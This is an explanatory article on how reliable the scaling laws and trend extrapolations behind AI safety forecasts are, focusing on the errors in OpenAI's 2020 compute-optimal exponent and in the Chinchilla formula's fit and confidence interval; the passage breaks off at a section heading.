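# How reliable are the scaling laws and trend estimates behind AI safety forecasts?

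## What the fitted curves are and how forecasts use them

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasts estimate when AI systems will be able to do particular things, such as most paid office work, or AI research without human help. Governments, companies and researchers who worry about the dangers of such systems use these estimates to judge how long they have to prepare. Many forecasts extend a curve. Researchers measure some property of past systems, pick a formula, and choose its constants so that it matches the measurements. The resulting curve is called a *fit*. Forecasters then read off the curve's value for a larger system or a later year.

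Some fits are *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a language model's errors to its size and the resources used to train it. Others are trends over time, such as the growth in computing power used for the largest models. Both kinds have been regular enough to be useful, but several of the best known have needed correction, in some cases after developers had begun to act on them.

### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

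A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next *token*, which is usually a word or part of a word. It computes these probabilities using a large set of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. During training, a program runs the model on existing text and adjusts the parameters to make the model assign a higher probability to the token that actually came next. By convention, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

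*Training compute*, C, is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the usual shortcut. Running the model on one token costs about 2N operations, because each parameter enters one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice that, another 4N. The total is 6N per token, so

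C ≈ 6ND.

DeepMind's Chinchilla, described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The shortcut, 6 × parameters × tokens, puts its training compute at 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For Gopher, an older DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³, about an eighth below the 5.76 × 10²³ that the paper reports. The shortcut also leaves out operations whose number grows with the length of text the model reads at once, so it is less accurate for models that take in very long documents.

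*Loss* measures how badly the model predicts. For each token in a test text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then the negative logarithm of that probability. The average over all tokens is the loss. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. Lower is better, but zero is out of reach, because text is not fully predictable: after "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable. The loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data is the *irreducible loss*, E. Hoffmann and colleagues put it into their scaling law explicitly:

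L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the added loss from using a finite model, and the third is the added loss from training it on finite data. A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants.

### Power laws and logarithmic axes

Each penalty term in that formula is a *power law*, meaning that one quantity equals a constant times another quantity raised to a fixed power, called the *exponent*. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) gives the example of a square, whose area is a power law in the length of its side, with exponent 2. In scaling laws the exponent is negative and close to zero, so loss falls slowly as resources grow.

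A power law, y = k·x^(−α), is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Taking the logarithm of both sides gives log y = log k − α·log x, which is a straight line with slope −α.

Zhao and Ren (2026) explain in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that a tenfold increase in the resource multiplies the excess loss (the part above E) by 10^(−α), where α is the exponent, and that halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times the resource. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the excess loss, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. This is easy to miss on a graph. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) notes that the best-known scaling plots cover many powers of ten on the horizontal axis and about half of one on the vertical, so a line from corner to corner shows severe diminishing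 returns.

The line is straight only after subtracting E, the irreducible loss, and people often skip that step. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a public family of language models, with and without E. Leaving it out nearly halved the exponent and made the fit's mean squared error almost ten times larger. The power law also holds only over a middle range of data. With very little data, a model does no better than a best guess, and with a great deal, its loss flattens near E.

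### How a small difference in the exponent grows

Suppose a researcher trains a few small models whose training compute spans a factor of ten, and the loss in the middle of that range is 4.0. Two power laws pass through that point, one with exponent 0.05 and one with 0.06. For simplicity, both omit the irreducible loss.

| Compute, relative to the middle of the data | Loss with exponent 0.05 | Loss with exponent 0.06 |
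|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (smallest model) | 4.24 | 4.29 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 3.2 (largest model) | 3.78 | 3.73 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 2.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The curves differ by about 1% over the range of the data. If repeated training runs of the same model vary by that much, the researcher has little chance of telling which curve is right. But after a further millionfold increase in compute, one curve gives 2.00 and the other 1.75.

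For forecasting dates, it is more useful to compare how much compute is needed to reduce the loss to 2. This takes about a million times the starting compute with an exponent of 0.05, and about a hundred thousand times with 0.06. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, that tenfold difference shifts the forecast date by about 20 months.

The example is plausible. Kaplan and colleagues reported exponents of 0.057 and 0.050 for loss against compute, the second after adjusting for how efficiently the training runs used their compute. They also calculated a point beyond which their laws contradict each other and must break down, and warned that it could move tenfold in either direction depending on the precise exponents.

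The choice of formula can matter even more. The blog post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares the 2020 law, a pure power law that falls towards zero, with the 2022 Chinchilla law, which has a floor of 1.69. Between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, the post's two formulas give losses within 3% of each other. At 10²⁸ FLOP, the 2020 formula gives 1.05 and the Chinchilla formula gives 1.74. Zhao and Ren use simulated data to show that predictions become more uncertain further from the measurements, but they still assume that the form of the curve and its floor are correct.

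### Growth rates and doubling times

Trends over time are usually exponential, meaning that the quantity grows by the same percentage every year. They plot as straight lines when the vertical axis is logarithmic and the time axis is linear, and they can be summarised by a *doubling time*. Forethought quotes estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, a doubling time of six months. Over the same period, better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year, which is called *algorithmic progress*. Multiplying the two rates gives the growth in *effective compute*, which on these figures is twelvefold a year, a doubling time of a little over three months. The evaluation organisation METR also fits an exponential trend to the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes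 a human, that an AI completes half the time.

Errors in a doubling time add up with every doubling. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, which is five years at an estimated six months each, but six years and eight months if the true doubling time is eight months.

### Two kinds of error

Researchers usually report a *confidence interval* with an exponent or a doubling time. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study, if the procedure's assumptions hold. One common procedure is the *bootstrap*, which refits the curve to many random samples of the data and measures how much the results vary. Hoffmann and colleagues did this with 100 samples, each containing 80% of their data. By one of their methods, the exponent relating the best model size to compute was 0.50, and the middle 80% of the refits gave values between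 0.488 and 0.502.

That spread reflects *sampling error*, the variation that comes from which data points happened to be collected, and it shrinks with more data. But every refit used the same formula, training recipe and rules for what to count. Other researchers could reasonably have made different choices and got an answer well outside the interval. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce this *analysis-choice error*.

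Barkeshli and colleagues computed bootstrap intervals for their scaling laws, but found that in nearly all cases the constants shifted when they changed the window, meaning the range of data included in the fit. The intervals do not cover those shifts. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reports one exponent fitted to only three points, too few for a meaningful bootstrap, so it gives an error bar that reflects the choice of window instead, which is more useful to a forecaster.

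Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, tested how much analysis choices affect scaling laws by refitting them to three datasets, changing one decision at a time. Using the 6ND shortcut instead of a full count of operations made no visible difference, but dropping models above about 100 million parameters substantially shifted the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters. They also surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 28 described how they fitted their curves and only 19 supplied analysis code. Most did not report checking their law meaningfully, and the field had no agreed view on how far beyond the data a scaling law stays accurate. Readers often cannot tell how much a published exponent depends on unreported choices.

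### From measurement to policy

Fitted curves reach policy in three steps. Researchers measure some systems and fit a curve. Forecasters extend the curve to a level they think matters, and choosing that level requires a further judgement. Officials and companies then use the forecast, or the fitted quantity itself, to decide when precautions should start. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends that governments tie their plans to observable triggers, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. Fitted curves also influence policy less formally. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR's graph helped spur advocacy for slowing AI development, including from the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

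Estimates can easily lose their uncertainty ranges when they are used in policy. A legal threshold, for example, is a single number, however wide the interval behind it. The RAND report recommends that influential forecasting models undergo the kind of adversarial testing that climate and macroeconomic models get, and lists independent validation among the things the field lacks.

The first step can be weaker than the finished forecast suggests. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of capability milestones but became an audit of the public record, because the record could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. Of 62 selected systems, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's programme. A flaw in the programme's shared tasks or methods would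 affect all 52, so they are not independent confirmations. Costa's sample includes many of the systems that a forecaster would want to use, though it is not a census.

### Four ways a regularity can fail

*The data were measured wrongly.* A compute figure may be an outsider's guess, or a test may mark correct answers as wrong. Costa found no training-compute estimate for 19 of 27 closed systems (those whose developers keep the parameters private), so anyone plotting those systems has to estimate it themselves. Random errors mostly make a trend noisier, but errors that grow with model size or time change its slope, which makes them more dangerous for extrapolation.

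*The curve was fitted wrongly.* The measurements are sound, but there is a mistake in the mathematics or the software. In the Pythia example, the fitted formula left out the irreducible loss. A fitting program can also stop too early or settle on a poor solution. Li and colleagues got noticeably different laws from the same data just by changing the program's starting values. This kind of failure is the easiest to find when the data are available, because anyone can redo the fit, and the hardest to find when the data are private.

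*The curve holds only under certain conditions.* Even a correct fit to correct data describes only particular models, trained in a particular way, over a particular range. Barkeshli and colleagues note that better training methods could change the exponents substantially if small and large models benefit unequally. A good theory would help identify these limits, but Kaplan and colleagues had none in 2020, and wrote of their scaling laws that it was therefore "difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". Often the only real test is to train a model outside the fitted range and check whether the curve still holds.

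*Scaling laws predict loss, but forecasts of danger depend on what AI systems can do.* Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish the claim that loss falls as a power law of compute, which an experiment could easily refute, from the claim that new abilities appear as loss falls. They argue that the second claim, as its proponents usually state it, is not testable because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. Even if a scaling law exactly predicted the loss of a model a thousand times larger, it would not show whether that model could break into a computer network. Better measurements of loss or a better fit would not settle that question without separate evidence connecting loss to the task.

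## The 2020 OpenAI scaling law and its mistaken advice on model size

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to choose between a larger model and more training data. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so doubling the parameters halves the number of training tokens. Loss is higher than necessary if the model is too small to make full use of its data or too large to be trained on enough of it. The split that gives the lowest loss is called *compute-optimal*. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for finding this split. The rule influenced the largest language models of the next two years, but its error grew with compute.

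### How the OpenAI researchers arrived at 0.73

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, mostly on the same schedule. Under that schedule, a run lasted 250,000 updates, each using a *batch* of about 524,000 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens. The *learning rate*, which sets the size of each update, rose during the first 3,000 updates (the warmup) and then fell gradually to zero (the decay). For each amount of compute, the researchers found the model with the lowest loss after using that much and plotted its size against compute.

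On logarithmic axes, the slope was 0.88. The researchers knew that a fixed batch size wasted compute, so they estimated how much each run would have needed with small batches. After this adjustment they got

best N ∝ C^0.73 and best D ∝ C^0.27.

The exponents add up to one because N times D has to grow in proportion to C. A separate calculation gave an exponent of 0.71 for model size, using a formula for loss in terms of model size and training steps. The researchers also found that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

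### What Chinchilla changed

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked the same question using more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the exponent in three ways. Picking the lowest loss from many training curves gave 0.50. Fixing nine compute budgets and finding the best model size for each gave 0.49. Fitting the formula L(N, D) gave 0.46, although Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later found a numerical error in that fit (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). The fixed-budget method gave similar exponents on two other datasets, 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for code. These results suggest that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

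| Increase in compute | Model size, 2020 law | Data, 2020 law | Model size and data, Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

After a thousandfold increase in compute, the 2020 law gives a model almost five times as large as the Chinchilla law does. The ratio of tokens to parameters falls by a factor of 24 under the 2020 law but stays the same under the Chinchilla law.

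Large models of the period were trained on very little data for their size. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Gopher had 1.1 tokens per parameter, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG had 0.5. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was.

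The 2020 law is only partly responsible for this. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that its optimum for a budget of 10²¹ FLOP would be 4.68 billion parameters. The same calculation gives about 310 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute and nearly 500 billion for Gopher's, so both models were smaller than the law's optimum. Kaplan and colleagues had pointed out that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size can be trained with at most 20% more compute, and that smaller models take less compute to run. Developers seem to have followed the law's general direction more than its numbers. They built ever larger models and left the training data at around 300 billion tokens.

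DeepMind tested its rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, it scored 65.1% against 54.4%, and did worse on only four of 62 tasks.

This comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a newer *optimizer* (the algorithm that turns prediction errors into parameter updates) and stored its parameters more precisely during training. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, these changes helped on their own. A smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence about how to split compute between model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues used 10²¹ FLOP each to train a 4.74-billion-parameter model, close to the 2020 recommendation, and a 2.80-billion-parameter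 model, close to their own. Both models had the same batch size, maximum learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one reached the lower loss.

### The learning-rate explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the learning rate schedule used in the 2020 paper had helped push the exponent up. A model's loss drops noticeably as its learning rate decays towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had planned the decay for 131 billion tokens, so a loss they read off after, say, 5 billion tokens came from a model whose learning rate was still high. A run planned for 5 billion tokens would have reached a lower loss, so the 2020 data made short training runs look worse than they needed to be.

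Hoffmann and colleagues supported this by training models with decay periods of different lengths. When the planned decay was more than 25% longer than the run, the final loss was clearly worse. But to explain the discrepancy, the schedule must also change which model size is best at each budget, and by different amounts at different budgets. If it raised every loss by a similar amount, the best size would stay the same. They did not test whether the schedule changes the best size, and two groups that did in 2024 found little effect.

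### Missing embedding parameters

The first layer of a language model is the *embedding*, a table with a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The last layer, or *head*, turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token. It is about the same size, and some models use a single table for both. Kaplan and colleagues left these tables out of both N and C because models of different depths then fell on a single curve.

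Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed that this choice could account for most of the disagreement. Their derivation starts with how the two kinds of parameters grow. If a model gets deeper in proportion to its width, the parameters in its middle layers grow with the cube of the width, while the embedding grows only with the width itself. Writing N for the count without embeddings, the total is then

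N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3).

A fit to the Chinchilla models gives ω a value of about 47,500. With this value, embeddings add about 5% to the parameter count of a model with N = 1 billion and double the count at N = 10 million. At N = 100,000, the model has 22 times as many embedding parameters as other parameters.

Next, Pearce and Song put this total into the Chinchilla formula and replaced D with C/(6N), where C also leaves out the embeddings:

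L = E + A/(N + ω·N^(1/3))^α + B/(C/(6N))^β.

For any given C, the best N is where the derivative of L with respect to N is zero. The best N does not follow a power law in C, because the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes depends on the size of the model. For very large models, embeddings hardly matter and the slope is β/(α + β), or about 0.51 with the corrected Chinchilla constants. For very small models, nearly all the parameters are embeddings, so the total grows only as N^(1/3). This replaces α with α/3 and raises the slope to about 0.76. Between these extremes, the slope is even higher over a narrow range around 10 million parameters.

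Finally, they simulated training curves for 20 models covering the 2020 study's range of sizes and fitted a straight line to the best ones. The line's slope was 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 study. So even if the Chinchilla law is exactly right, someone who counts parameters as the 2020 study did and uses models as small should get roughly the same answer.

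Pearce and Song also trained five models with between 0.8 and 4.6 million parameters each, including embeddings. The same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Switching from Kaplan's type of decay schedule to Chinchilla's raised the exponent only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas it should have fallen if Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation were right. Results from five models this small are weak evidence by themselves, but they agree with the derivation.

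The same analysis resolves a second disagreement, about how fast loss falls as compute (C) grows. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as C^(−0.057), while in the corrected Chinchilla law the excess loss, above the irreducible part, falls as C^(−0.178). Pearce and Song fitted the 2020 formula, which has no irreducible loss, to their simulated small models and got exponents of −0.066 to −0.069, closer to the 2020 figure than to Chinchilla's.

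### Repeating the 2020 study and correcting it

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used more than 900 new training runs, covering 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two datasets of web text. They reproduced the 2020 result, then corrected one suspected problem at a time. The exponents below describe how N scales with C, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

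| Set-up | RefinedWeb data | OpenWebText2 data |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 0.864 (0.82–0.90) |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 0.699 (0.66–0.72) |
| Warmup also shortened for small models | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 0.603 (0.57–0.63) |
| Decay also matched to each run's length | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 0.574 (0.54–0.61) |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 0.518 (0.49–0.54) |

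The reproduction starts near 0.88, not 0.73, because it leaves out Kaplan and colleagues' adjustment for batch size.

Including the last layer makes the biggest difference. Leaving it out understates the compute of the largest model by about 8% and of the smallest by more than 90%. Because the percentage error shrinks as models grow, it changes the slope of the line, whereas an equal percentage error at every size would only have shifted it.

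The warmup problem comes from using the same 3,000-update warmup for every model. This warmup takes 1.57 billion tokens, which is close to or more than the ideal amount of training data for small models. These models had to train for too long to get past the warmup, so the best amount of data looked too high at small budgets. As a result, the best amount of data seemed to grow more slowly with budget than it does, and the best model size seemed to grow faster. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

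The remaining gap was due to settings that suited large models better than small ones. With batches of 524,000 tokens, a small model reaches its compute-optimal point after only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose a batch size, a learning rate and one further optimizer setting for each model size. This gave an exponent of almost exactly 0.50 on RefinedWeb, even though they kept the learning rate constant after warmup. When they extended the resulting law to Chinchilla's compute, it gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

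Learning-rate decay is therefore not necessary to get the Chinchilla result, since it has little effect on the best way to divide compute between model size and training data. It is still worth using, because Porian and colleagues found that it lowers the loss substantially, and more so at larger scales.

They also checked the published 0.73. When they kept the tuned settings but restored the old compute count and the long warmup, they got 0.717. Kaplan and colleagues' batch-size adjustment had apparently fixed most of the tuning problem, so the remaining error in the published figure came mainly from the last layer and the warmup.

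The two replications largely agree, since the embeddings that Pearce and Song found missing from the 2020 study's parameter count and the last layer that Porian and colleagues found missing are much the same omission. They differ on how much of the gap it explains. Pearce and Song could explain the whole gap by parameter counting, but they did not study warmup, and they used much smaller models, in which embeddings make up a larger share of the parameters. Porian and colleagues' experiments were close to the 2020 study in scale, so their breakdown is the better guide to what happened in it. They tuned their settings for runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured the Chinchilla answer, but they estimated that this had little effect.

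The confidence intervals in the table illustrate analysis-choice error. On RefinedWeb, no two of the five intervals overlap. The uncorrected data also fit a straight line with an R² of 0.999 (1 would be perfect), slightly better than the 0.997 of the final version. Neither the close fit nor the narrow interval revealed that the exponent was about two-thirds too high. All the experiments Porian and colleagues ran to find the causes took about 1% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

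### Was it a "bug"?

The argument became public again in July 2026, when Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimizing language models at OpenAI, wrote in a blog post, *Scaling Laws, Honestly*, that the original scaling law was wrong because of a bug. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), in *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, turned this into a story about OpenAI misleading the whole industry and wasting a huge amount of compute.

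In Xinzhiyuan's account, Almeida makes three points. The OpenAI researchers trained every model on the same 130 billion or so tokens. They decayed the learning rate to zero as training approached that limit, so the loss levelled off and the models seemed to have nothing more to learn. They also reported that results were "largely independent of learning rate schedule", which discouraged others from examining the schedule. Almeida says he missed the problem too. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), an essay that traces the story's sources, adds that he asks only for a corrective note on the original paper.

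His first two points describe the training plan correctly but do not explain the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues found the best model sizes by reading losses partway through training, so they were not comparing models that had all seen 130 billion tokens. Porian and colleagues found that the best runs at these budgets never used more than 10 billion tokens. By 10 billion tokens, the learning rate had decayed by less than 1.5%, far too little to make the curves level off. Decay may have had more influence on Kaplan and colleagues' other calculation, which gave 0.71, because that calculation used every training step after the warmup.

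Almeida's third point is better supported. Kaplan and colleagues' full statement was about results "at convergence", when further training no longer helps, and compute-optimal training stops well before that. They acknowledged in their caveats that they had not tried higher learning rates for shorter runs. Their check therefore didn't cover compute-optimal runs, where both the learning rate and the warmup, which is part of the schedule, turned out to matter.

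The law was wrong, and Almeida's request for a note on the paper is reasonable, but "bug" is a misleading word for the problem. Nobody has pointed to a line of code that did something unintended. The paper described how parameters were counted and how long the warmup lasted, and both choices were harmless for large models.

The claims about waste are also exaggerated. By the Chinchilla formula with its corrected constants, a better split between model size and training data would have reached GPT-3's loss with about 60% of the compute, and Gopher's with about half. This is a large saving, and estimates of algorithmic progress count it as a gain, but far from all of the compute was wasted. Xinzhiyuan also reported that French models learn grammar 50 to 100 times more efficiently than English ones, a claim that *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* traced to a reader's comment under Almeida's post.

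Doubtful explanations also persist in more sober sources. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, attributes the 2020 error to the researchers' use of unfinished training runs instead of runs trained to convergence. But Porian and colleagues got the right exponent from losses measured partway through training.

### The contradiction that the 2020 paper reported

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. Under their compute-optimal rule, data grows with compute, C, as about C^0.26. But their results on *overfitting*, in which a model learns its training text too specifically and does worse on new text, implied that data must grow as C^0.54 to keep up with the growing models. If data grows only as C^0.26, the law for loss against data allows loss to fall only as C^(−0.03), while the law for loss against compute has it falling as C^(−0.05).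 With enough compute, the second law would predict a lower loss than the first allows.

They put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. They called this "many orders of magnitude away", but it is only about 1.5 times the compute that DeepMind used for Gopher a year or two later. They suggested that the crossing might mark the point where models had extracted all the reliable information in text, and did not take it as a sign that the allocation rule might be wrong. The 0.54 is close to Chinchilla's exponent for data, although it came from a different argument. nostalgebraist discussed the inconsistency at the time in *the scaling "inconsistency"*, along with a later OpenAI paper that offered a new explanation for it.

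### What survived

The finding that loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale has held up, provided the formula includes an irreducible loss. Porian and colleagues fitted such a curve to their tuned runs and found an exponent of about 0.1, twice the 2020 value. They then trained a 901-million-parameter model with more compute than any run in the fit, and its loss matched the predicted trend.

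Hoffmann and colleagues also confirmed that training a large model until its loss stops falling is wasteful. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's exact shape matters little as long as its total size stays the same, and their critics have used this finding. Pearce and Song relied on it in their derivation, and Porian and colleagues took their range of model shapes from it.

The corrected exponent is less certain far beyond the data. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their results, which suggests that the best models at very large budgets may be smaller than their law implies. *Agentic Large Language Models* also points out that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter only minimises loss for a fixed *training* budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model also has to pay to run it, which favours a smaller model trained for longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version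 of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

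## The fitting error in the Chinchilla law and what survived its correction

The Chinchilla paper replaced OpenAI's advice on model size, but it contained a mistake of its own. It estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways. One of them, which produced the formula that other researchers later reused, gave a somewhat different answer from the other two, with an implausibly narrow confidence interval. No one published the reason until two years later.

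### Three ways to find the best model size

In the *training-curve method*, Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size four times, with planned run lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. Each run produced a curve of loss against compute. At each of 1,500 compute levels, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size. They then fitted a power law to these sizes.

For the *fixed-budget method*, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used models of different sizes trained at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The losses for each budget form a U-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The paper fitted a parabola to each curve and drew a line through the nine lowest points.

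In the *formula method*, they took the final losses from both sets of experiments and fitted a single equation to all of them:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The other two methods give only the best model size. The formula also predicts the loss for any combination of parameters and tokens, including untested ones, which is why theorists and forecasters use it.

### From the formula to the exponent

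With a fixed budget, C = 6ND, so choosing N also fixes D at C/(6N). Putting this into the formula leaves an equation in N alone. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Replacing D with C/(6N) again and solving for N gives

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) · (C/6)^β, so best N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)).

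The irreducible loss, E, does not affect the best model size. A and B affect how large the best model is at a given budget, but only α and β determine how fast that size grows with the budget. The same steps give an exponent of α/(α+β) for tokens. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half and the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget.

The published constants give 0.2849/(0.3392 + 0.2849), or 0.456. The rounded values printed in the paper, 0.34 and 0.28, give 0.452. The corrected constants give 0.3658/(0.3478 + 0.3658), or 0.513. This small difference reverses the direction of the advice, because the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute when the result is below one half and falls when it is above.

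| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.0 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085 and 0.3658 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.456 | 0.513 |
| Best model at Chinchilla's compute | 41 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute | 59 | 18 |
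| Best model at 10²⁶ FLOP | 420 billion parameters, 39 trillion tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 16 trillion tokens |
| Tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP | 93 | 16 |

Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens match the corrected formula but not the published one.

### Why the original fit was wrong

The corrected constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling*, by Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI. They recovered the data from a scatter plot in the Chinchilla paper. The plot was a vector graphic, so its file stored the coordinates and colour of every point. The coordinates gave each model's size and compute, and the colour gave its loss. Because the colour scale had 256 shades, the recovered losses are accurate only to about 0.01.

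This produced 245 training runs. Five of them had strangely high losses and very little data for their model size, so Besiroglu and colleagues left them out. Including them made the constants less certain but hardly changed the exponent.

The published formula fitted the recovered data badly, for two reasons. The more serious one was in the fitting software. Such software starts from a guess, changes the constants step by step to reduce the total mismatch between formula and data, and stops when the improvement falls below a threshold. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the mismatch over their training runs instead of adding it up. The sum and the average are lowest at the same constants, but with more than 400 runs, averaging made every improvement more than 400 times smaller. The improvements therefore fell below the threshold before the program had reached the best fit.

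This mistake is easy to make because a program can get A and B badly wrong while barely affecting the fit. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how sharply the mismatch rises as the five constants move away from their best values. On a simulated example, the curvature was about 350 billion times greater in the steepest direction than in the flattest, and A and B lie along the flat directions. The paper recommends searching only over α and β, since the best E, A and B for any given pair follow from ordinary least squares. In its example, this cut the ratio to 11.

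The other reason was that the paper rounded β to 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues found the fuller value, 0.2849, in comments in the paper's source file. For 100 billion tokens, using 0.28 makes the data term about 13% too large, which adds roughly 0.04 to the predicted loss. Rounding accounted for most of the visible misfit, but the software error still mattered, because restoring the missing digits leaves an exponent of 0.456 and the wrong advice for large models.

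### The impossible confidence interval

Hoffmann and colleagues reported an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent from the formula method, a width of 0.001. When Besiroglu and colleagues ran the fit to completion, they got a width of about 0.05, fifty times larger. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so narrowing the interval fiftyfold would take 2,500 times as much data. That would mean 600,000 training runs instead of 240, and DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500.

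The software error also explains why the interval was narrow. The refits in Hoffmann and colleagues' bootstrap stopped early too, close to where they had started, so they all gave nearly the same answer.

After the first version of *Chinchilla Scaling* appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, confirmed on Twitter that his team had averaged instead of summing, and that this had stopped both the main fit and the bootstrap early. His confirmation makes the recovered data more credible, since a mistake in reading the plot was the obvious alternative explanation for the discrepancy.

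Attentive readers could have noticed the problem in 2022 from the paper's own table. It gave 80% intervals of 0.488 to 0.502 for the training-curve method and 0.462 to 0.534 for the fixed-budget method, and neither overlaps with the formula's 0.454 to 0.455. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the formula favoured smaller models. They attributed this to their fitting procedure, which gave more weight to the large runs, where the best model size seemed to grow more slowly. That explanation was sensible, but the difference turned out to come mostly from unfinished optimisation.

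The error had little effect on Chinchilla itself. The three methods put the best size for its budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind chose the upper end. The error mattered more for later research that used the published formula. Besiroglu and colleagues cite theoretical work on why scaling laws exist and calculations of how to divide spending between training and use as examples. Forecasts that used the published constants also contain the error.

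With the correction, all three methods give an exponent near one half and a ratio near 20 tokens per parameter for models of Chinchilla's size. The ratio is less certain for larger models, and at 10²⁶ FLOP and above the corrected fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40.

### A bias in the fixed-budget method

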